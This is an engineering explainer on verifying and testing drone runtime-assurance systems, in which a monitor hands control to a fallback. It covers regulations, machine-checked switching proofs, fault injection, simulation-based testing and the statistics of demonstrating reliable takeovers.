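The proposal relies heavily on automation. DroneXL (2025) quotes the FAA's argument that the people involved should not need pilot certificates, because the pilot's role shrinks as drones become more autonomous. According to the training company Pilot Institute, a flight coordinator could watch several drones at once but would have only simplified controls. If the coordinator cannot steer the ridge drone by hand, then after a handover they can only choose among actions the drone can already perform on its own, so the fallback has to be good enough to work without a human pilot.

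A proposed FAA rule would, in some circumstances, require crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position to give way to drones, except near airports and over the most densely populated areas. AVweb notes that the FAA reopened the comment period on this requirement in January 2026, and that a later report by the US Government Accountability Office found gaps in the FAA's planning for collision avoidance. A helicopter pilot can hardly give way to a small drone she cannot see, and a takeover may make the drone turn or climb without warning. The fallback therefore needs its own way to detect other aircraft, which is hardest when they broadcast nothing.

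### European rules and the SORA method

European Union rules sort drone flights by risk. Low-risk flights need no prior authorisation, but a flight like the ridge delivery normally falls into the "specific" category, so the operator must assess the risks and obtain authorisation. Operators usually do this assessment with the *Specific Operations Risk Assessment* (SORA), a method developed by an international group of aviation authorities. It combines the risk to people on the ground with the risk to other aircraft to give a level from I to VI, which determines how much evidence the operator must provide. Giacomossi and colleagues place their search over thinly populated land at level IV.

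SORA treats containment separately, because a drone flying over an empty valley could stray and reach a town. Under version 2.0 of the method (2019), no probable failure may take the drone out of its planned operating area. If the neighbouring area is especially sensitive, such as one with a crowd, the chance of leaving the operating area must be below one in 10,000 per flight hour, and no single failure may take the drone beyond the safety buffer around the operating area. Version 2.5 (2024) revised these requirements and divided them into several grades.

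The ban on single failures in effect requires independence. If the ridge drone's geofence monitor and its planner use the same satellite receiver, one wrong position can both send the drone over the fence and keep the monitor from detecting the crossing. The operator would need a second source of position or a way to end the flight that does not depend on that receiver.

EU product rules are more explicit for drones in classes C5 and C6, which operators fly under two standard scenarios. These drones must have a way to terminate the flight that is independent of the automatic flight control system. A command that travels through the autopilot does not qualify, even if it has worked in every test. For most classes, the rules also require drones to respond predictably to a lost link. The drone must try to recover the link and, if it cannot, end the flight in a way that reduces the effect on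 other people. Returning home may satisfy this rule, but the operator still has to check where the route leads.

### Armed drones

US Defense Department Directive 3000.09, revised in January 2023, covers autonomy in weapons, not flight safety in general. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. A weapon must complete an engagement within the time and area that commanders and operators intended. If it can't, it must break off the engagement or get further input from an operator before continuing. The system must also be robust enough to minimise the probability and consequences of failures.

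For an armed drone, these requirements call for two separate fallbacks, one to stop the attack and one to keep the aircraft under control. A single fallback that cut the motors would stop the attack but might drop a live weapon on a village. The monitor that checks the attack should therefore be able to disable the weapon while the flight controller keeps the drone flying, and a fault in the flight controller should not be able to re-enable the weapon.

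## Testing the takeover

A delivery company could send the ridge drone at a hillside, watch the fallback brake in time, and still know little about whether the takeover is safe. The air may have been calm, or the monitor may have triggered early by luck. Engineers need separate evidence for five claims:

- The monitor orders the takeover while the fallback can still save the drone.
- The switch passes the fallback's commands to the motors, and no others.
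- The fallback recovers from every state in which it may receive the drone.
- Control returns to the primary only when the drone is safe enough, and without chattering.
- False takeovers are rare.

A drone can satisfy some of these claims and fail others. A monitor that triggered a takeover on every flight would never be late, but the drone would never complete a delivery. The claims also need different kinds of evidence. Proof is suitable for the monitor's timing and the fallback's reach, because both must hold for every possible behaviour of the primary. Bench tests can reveal a sticking switch, but measuring how often the monitor is wrong requires many ordinary flights.

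### A proof checked by machine

Desai and colleagues proved SOTER's switching rule by hand. In *A Formal Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance* (2024), Slagel, White and colleagues at NASA's Langley Research Center wrote a similar proof for PVS, a program that accepts a proof step only if it follows from the rules of logic.

They model the arrangement as a loop. At each check, the monitor tests a switching condition M. If M holds, the primary flies for at most τ seconds until the next check. If M fails, the fallback flies. The aim is to prove that a safety property S, such as "the drone is at least 10 m from the rock", holds however often the loop repeats. Engineers also choose a handover condition G, which describes states that the fallback can safely inherit. They then have three obligations left to prove for their own drone:

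1. At the start, S is true, and so is either M or G.
2. From any safe state, whatever the primary does between checks, S stays true, and either M or G is true afterwards.
3. From any state in which G is true, the fallback keeps S true for as long as it flies.

The general proof shows that these three together make the whole loop safe. It treats the primary as a black box, assuming only limits on what it can do, such as a maximum acceleration. Engineers can therefore replace one neural network with another without repeating the proof, as long as the new one respects the same limits.

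In the team's example, a vehicle starts from rest and must stop before a line in front of a wall. The primary can accelerate at up to A, and the fallback brakes at A. The proof works only if

time between checks ≤ √(distance to the line / A)

The ridge drone hovers 20 m from such a line and can accelerate or brake at 5 m/s², so the limit is 2 seconds. In that time at full acceleration, it covers 10 m and reaches 10 m/s, and it needs the other 10 m to stop. Slagel and colleagues report that working through the proof was crucial to discovering this limit. A test team that happened to use a gentle primary controller might never have noticed it.

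The same team then applied the framework to drones in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*. One example has two aircraft flying straight at each other. The fallback moves its drone sideways until the two are a distance D apart, and it has to start when the gap is still

D + 2V(τ + √(2D / A))

where V is the top speed of either aircraft and A is the sideways acceleration. The square root is the time needed to move sideways by D, and the aircraft may close at 2V during that time and during the wait for the next check. With a D of 20 m, a V of 15 m/s and an A of 5 m/s², the ridge drone must start 108 m away if it checks every 0.1 seconds, and 135 m away if it checks once a second. The proof also requires the time between checks to be less than √(2D / A), which is 2.8 seconds here.

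Another example keeps a winged drone inside a circular area. Engineers add a warning ring around the zone where the primary may fly, and the fallback turns the drone back when it enters the ring. The ring must be as wide as the distance flown between checks plus twice the largest turning radius. The tilt-wing drone described earlier has a turning radius of 76 m at 25 m/s and is checked once a second, so its ring must be 177 m wide.

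These examples also allow the primary to regain control, which adds the requirement that the fallback hand back control only when M holds again. Another rule proves that at least one possible run of the fallback returns the drone to such a state, which is weaker than proving that every run does.

Every number in these proofs depends on an assumption that somebody has to check outside the proof. If the oncoming aircraft were a light aeroplane flying at 50 m/s, the drone would have to start its manoeuvre 210 m away instead of 108 m. The model of the winged drone leaves out wind. During a half turn, which takes almost 10 seconds, a 10 m/s wind would carry that drone about 95 m, more than half the width of the ring.

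### Checking the monitor's own code

A proof of the switching rule doesn't cover the program that carries it out. NASA engineers write some of their monitors in Copilot, a language for stating conditions on streams of sensor readings, and a compiler translates the monitors into C. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (Scott, Perez and colleagues, 2025) describes CopilotVerifier, a tool that checks each translation.

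The tool compares the Copilot monitor with the C program one time step at a time. It proves that the two start in matching states, that a step from matching states leads to matching states, and that both raise the same alarms with the same data. They therefore behave alike for a flight of any length. By default, the tool also proves that the C program cannot crash. For a toy thermostat that averages five temperature readings, the tool completed 5 small proofs about the starting state and 44 about the step.

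While building the tool, the team found several bugs in Copilot itself, including unsafe use of memory. Another bug made the translated program's sign function return 1 for zero instead of 0. A monitor that applied this function to the ridge drone's vertical speed would have treated hovering as climbing.

Monitors checked this way have flown on drones at Langley. They watched for dangerous changes of flight mode, such as a switch to autopilot without a GPS signal, and raised an alert before the change happened. To justify carrying them, the engineers presented three kinds of evidence:

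- the proof that the C code matched the Copilot monitor
- randomised tests and memory measurements, as evidence that the monitors used a bounded amount of time and memory
- randomised tests for crashes and errors

These items make a good case that the monitors would not harm the drone carrying them, though only the first is a proof. They don't show how many dangerous mode changes the monitors would catch, and Scott and colleagues give no figures on that.

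The proof assumes that the tool's models of Copilot and of the compiled code are accurate, and that the C compiler works correctly, including at higher optimisation settings than the ones the tool checks. For decimal arithmetic, it normally confirms only that both programs perform the same operations in the same order. It doesn't cover the code that responds to an alarm, which on the ridge drone would be the switch. It also doesn't show that the rules themselves are correct. If an engineer wrote the minimum height in feet and the drone measured metres, the code would still pass CopilotVerifier's checks.

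### Simulation with the real autopilot

In *software-in-the-loop* simulation, the actual autopilot program runs on an ordinary computer while a second program calculates the drone's motion and supplies simulated sensor readings. Engineers can crash the simulated drone repeatedly without damaging hardware. This method is good at finding logic errors, bad settings and programs that interfere with each other. For instance, SOTER's 34 simulated crashes revealed delays that its proof had assumed would not occur.

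In *Safety assurance challenges for autonomous drones in Underground Mining Environments*, Ryan, Badyal and colleagues used simulation to test a fallback that flies a drone home if it loses contact with its pilot. The fallback records all the pilot's commands during the flight and replays them in reverse to return. It cannot simply land the drone, which inspects freshly blasted tunnels, because the battery could ignite methane or coal dust in a crash.

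In the first simulations, a mistake in the team's model of the control logic prevented the drone from reversing the commands at all. After the team corrected the mistake, the drone still drifted off its path. Reversed commands cannot correct for a draught or a dusty propeller, just as the stored plan in Black-Box Simplex cannot correct for a gust. The drift strengthened the case for having the drone also locate itself by the survey markers on the tunnel roof.

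Software-in-the-loop simulation misses faults in the equipment it replaces. It runs on an office computer, whose timing differs from the flight computer's, and it does not reproduce voltage drops or loose cables.

### Injected faults in a simulated mine

Most simulated flights go well, so engineers have to cause faults to test the takeover. In *fault injection*, they delay a message, freeze a sensor or corrupt a setting, and observe what happens. Proma, Hodge and Alexander (2025) did this in *SCALOFT* with a simulated PX4 quadcopter surveying a mine reconstructed from laser scans of a mock-up.

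The possible missions differ in five ways: whether the drone has to turn a corner, whether an obstacle blocks the path, whether a waypoint lies near a wall, whether the mine is lit, and whether a person is present. These yes-or-no conditions give 32 situations. The software picks situations at random, marks them off on a grid and records any violation of two rules: the drone must never collide, and it must slow down near a person.

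In total darkness, the drone followed its route for a short distance and turned a corner using its depth camera, then hit a bar. The team also injected three faults, which they chose using prompt words from industrial hazard analysis.

| Prompt word | Injected fault | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Late | The drone detects a person 3 seconds late | It did not slow down |
| Unintended | A false collision alarm every 20 seconds | It hit a wall |
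| More | A larger threshold for reaching a goal | It went off course and collided before the next waypoint |

The false alarm is the most instructive case for a takeover. The drone detected a collision when nothing was wrong in its surroundings, and its response led to a real collision. Tests that check only whether the monitor catches dangers would miss this kind of failure.

Proma and colleagues show that their checks can detect the effects of three plausible faults, which they acknowledge is a modest result. Testing every square in the grid would not make the drone safe either, because each square is one combination of two-valued labels, and "obstacle on the path" covers everything from a post to a rockfall. Random selection would also take about 130 flights on average to visit all 32 squares, and with ten axes it would take about 7,700 to visit all 1,024.

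The same prompt words apply to the ridge drone. The takeover order could arrive late, arrive without cause, or never arrive, and the fallback could brake too hard or too weakly. Fault injection misses any fault that nobody thought of, and the faults engineers inject tend to be simpler than real ones. For example, a real height sensor may fail for half a second at a time, and only when it is cold.

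### Searching for the flight that fails

Engineers can have a program search for test situations instead of choosing them by hand. The program runs a flight, measures how close the drone came to an accident, changes the surroundings slightly and repeats the flight. It keeps the changes that brought the drone closer to an accident.

Khatiri, Saurabh and colleagues introduced an annual competition for such programs in *SBFT Tool Competition 2024* (2024). Since 2025 it has run at two software-testing events, and ICST's *UAV Testing Competition* describes the 2026 task. Each program places box-shaped obstacles around the route of a simulated drone that runs PX4's obstacle-avoidance software. The boxes must not overlap and must fit inside an area of 70 by 40 m, according to *Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs* (2026). A program scores higher the closer the drone comes to a box and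 the more the program's layouts differ, because repeating the same layout would teach engineers little. The organisers of one 2025 edition used three case studies (*ICST 2025 UAV testing competition*).

Computing time limits the search. *Pseudo-Random UAV Test Generation Using Low-Fidelity Path Simulator* (2025) describes a 2025 entry and notes that one full simulation can take several minutes. The tool therefore first tries each layout in a rough simulator that uses the same route planner but runs about ten times faster. It must then confirm the promising layouts in the full simulation. The 2025 rules count a flight as dangerous if the drone comes within 1.5 m of an obstacle.

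The competition ranks test generators, not autopilots, so even a winning score does not measure PX4's failure rate. The share of dangerous flights depends mainly on how intensively the generator searches for them. When Khatiri's team tested the hesitation detector, the share was almost twice as high in flights from a search that concentrated on dangerous layouts as in the more varied set. For a delivery drone flying ordinary routes, the share might be far lower than in either set.

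A search is therefore a good way to find a failure but a poor way to show that none exists. If it finds nothing after 1,000 flights, the drone may be safe, or the search may have missed the conditions that cause a failure. The competition also tests how well the main software avoids boxes. To test a takeover, engineers would instead have the program minimise the drone's clearance after the fallback takes control, and let it vary the wind and the moment of takeover as well as the obstacles.

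### The bench and the open air

On a test bench, engineers connect the real flight computers, cables and motors to simulated sensor readings. They can then measure how long the switch takes and check whether the fallback keeps working after a fault in the primary. In a design like the University of Kansas's, they could freeze the fast computer and time how long the simple one takes to gain control. They could also drop the supply voltage as a full-thrust climb would, or flood a data cable with messages. A bench test misses effects that depend on moving air, such as a propeller losing thrust in its own wake.

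Flight tests involve real air, vibration and sensors. Only they can reveal effects that the simulator's designers left out, such as the message delays that appeared in field tests of terrain models but not in simulation. But flights are slow and expensive, and the most informative ones risk the drone. Ryan and colleagues limit physical tests to simple, non-destructive ones, in a space without the mine's dust and heat. For the ridge drone, a sensible compromise is to fly at a safe height over a flat field while the monitor uses a map with an imaginary ridge. A late takeover then does no damage, and engineers can measure the real delay and braking distance. However, this test does not reproduce the sinking air behind a real ridge.

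### A test series for the ridge flight

A test series for the ridge drone could vary four things together.

| Factor | Values |
|---|---|
| Wind | Calm; 9 m/s tail wind; 9 m/s headwind with air sinking at 5 m/s; 12 m/s tail wind |
| Terrain map | Correct; crest 5 m higher than mapped; 20 m trees missing |
| Sensor fault | None; height reads 6 m too high; height frozen; position drifts at 0.5 m/s |
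| Moment of takeover | Climbing towards the ridge; 100 m before the crest; over the crest; 500 m beyond it; last 20 m of the descent |

At the chosen moment, the test software makes the primary controller steer towards the nearest ground at full speed. The table gives 240 combinations (4 × 3 × 4 × 5), and running each with ten different gust patterns makes 2,400 simulated flights. At five minutes a flight, the series would take 200 hours on one computer or 20 hours on ten.

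The tests combine factors because the drone may survive each one alone. Suppose it plans to cross the crest with 50 m to spare. Sinking air lowers it by 14 m, as calculated earlier, and missing trees reduce the clearance by 20 m. If its position has drifted for 40 seconds, it is 20 m off course, which on a 45-degree slope reduces the clearance by another 20 m. Any two of these leave at least 10 m, but all three add up to 54 m, so the drone hits the trees 4 m below their tops. It would have passed tests that changed only one or two factors at a time.

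Engineers should write down the pass criteria before the first flight, because they may be tempted to explain away a near miss afterwards. They should judge each flight by the simulator's record of where the drone really was, since the drone's own estimate contains the injected error.

| Claim | Pass criterion |
|---|---|
| The monitor is in time | When the fallback's first command reaches the motors, the drone still has room to stop, turn or climb clear |
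| The switch works | That command arrives within 0.1 s of the order, and only one controller ever has the motors |
| The fallback recovers | The drone stays 5 m clear of the real ground and trees until it lands, and lands at a permitted site with charge left |
| Control returns safely | The primary regains control only inside the safer set, with no second takeover within 10 s unless the test injects a new fault |
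| False takeovers are rare | No takeover in 300 further flights with a healthy primary, working sensors and permitted weather |

The series fails if any flight fails. The combination above would fail, and the engineers would then have to raise the crossing by at least 9 m, to 59 m, or give the drone a way to detect the trees. After any change, they should repeat the whole series with new gust patterns, because the old patterns would only test whether they had fixed the failures they already knew about.

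The grid does not measure how often the drone would fail in service. If sinking air, missing trees and a drifting position each occurred independently on one flight in 100, all three would occur together on one flight in a million. The grid gives that combination the same weight as a calm day with no faults. To estimate a failure rate, engineers need a second set of flights, with each condition occurring as often as it does on the real route.

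### How many takeovers are enough

Suppose each takeover fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that n takeovers in a row all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that p is below some value, engineers need so many successes that a drone with that value would have had at most a 5% chance of producing them:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≈ 3 / p

To show that the takeover fails no more than once in 1,000 attempts, engineers need about 3,000 takeovers without a failure. The F-16's 1,670 successful fly-ups would not be enough. If the engineers want to allow for a failure or two, they have to plan a longer test from the outset.

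| Failures allowed | Takeovers needed to claim fewer than 1 failure in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4,700 |
| 2 | 6,300 |

A drone that only just meets the requirement will almost certainly fail this test. Even a drone with a true failure rate of one in 3,000, a third of the rate allowed, has only a 37% chance of completing 3,000 takeovers without a failure. To have a 90% chance, it needs a true rate of about one in 30,000.

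The takeovers must also be independent, because three thousand repetitions of the same takeover at the same point in the same wind provide little more evidence than one.

The same arithmetic applies to failures per flight hour, but the amount of testing soon becomes impractical. Demonstrating the target discussed earlier for search-and-rescue drones, one uncontrolled crash in ten million hours, would require about 30 million flight hours without a crash. One drone flying day and night would need more than 3,400 years, and a fleet of 1,000 would need almost three and a half years. By then the manufacturer would have changed the software many times, and after each change it would be unclear how much of the earlier flight record still counted as evidence.

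Engineers can reach such a target only by dividing it. If the primary does something dangerous less than once in 10,000 hours, and the takeover fails less than once in 1,000 attempts, the product is one crash in ten million hours. Showing the two parts separately takes about 30,000 flight hours and 3,000 takeovers, which a company could manage. (Since each claim has 95% confidence, the confidence in both together may be as low as 90%.)

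The division has two weaknesses. A primary that reliable would take 30 million hours to produce 3,000 dangerous situations unprovoked, so engineers have to provoke them, and the provoked situations may be easier to handle than the real ones. Multiplying the two rates also assumes that the two kinds of failure are independent, and a few common-cause failures would be enough to make the system miss the target. Tests that inject faults only into the primary would not reveal those common-cause failures.

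For the rest, engineers have to rely on proof and on evidence about components. A proof covers every command that the primary could send within its limits, including those that no test would try. The real drone may not match the proof's assumptions, but engineers can check this in a reasonable number of flights. If the drone brakes at 5 m/s² or better in 59 independent trials out of 59, they can claim with 95% confidence that it will do so at least 95% of the time. Braking could still be weaker on one flight in 20, so a careful engineer would use 4 m/s² in the proof and accept the longer takeover distance. Bench measurements can support the assumed switching delay in the same way, and a check such as CopilotVerifier's can support the assumption that the monitor's code does what its rule requires.

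### What a simulated pass leaves out

Three thousand simulated takeovers without a failure are evidence that the takeover works for the simulated drone in simulated weather. How far that evidence applies to the real drone depends on details that are easy to overlook.

If the simulator builds its hills from the same elevation data as the drone's map, the map always matches the simulated terrain, and no number of simulated flights will reveal a crest missing from the data. The test series above deliberately adds map error, but the size of that error is a guess until someone surveys the real ridge.

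Simulated sensor errors may be simpler than real ones. A simple simulator adds an independent random error to each reading, and requiring three alarms in a row then removes almost all false takeovers. As the earlier calculation showed, the same rule removes few of them when errors last for several readings. The monitor's code is the same in both cases, and only one line of the sensor model differs.

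Simulated wind has a similar weakness. A steady wind with random gusts is easy to calculate but leaves out the long downdraughts behind a steep crest. A fallback that copes with ten thousand short gusts may still fail in a long downdraught.

Engineers can test the simulator by giving it the commands and weather from a real flight and comparing its path with the recorded one. They should do this with flights they did not use to tune it, including some with takeovers. If the real drone takes 28 m to stop where the simulated one takes 22.5 m, they have to correct the simulator and run the series again. Agreement in light winds is weak support for results at 12 m/s, because the simulator may be wrong in winds the real drone has not flown in.
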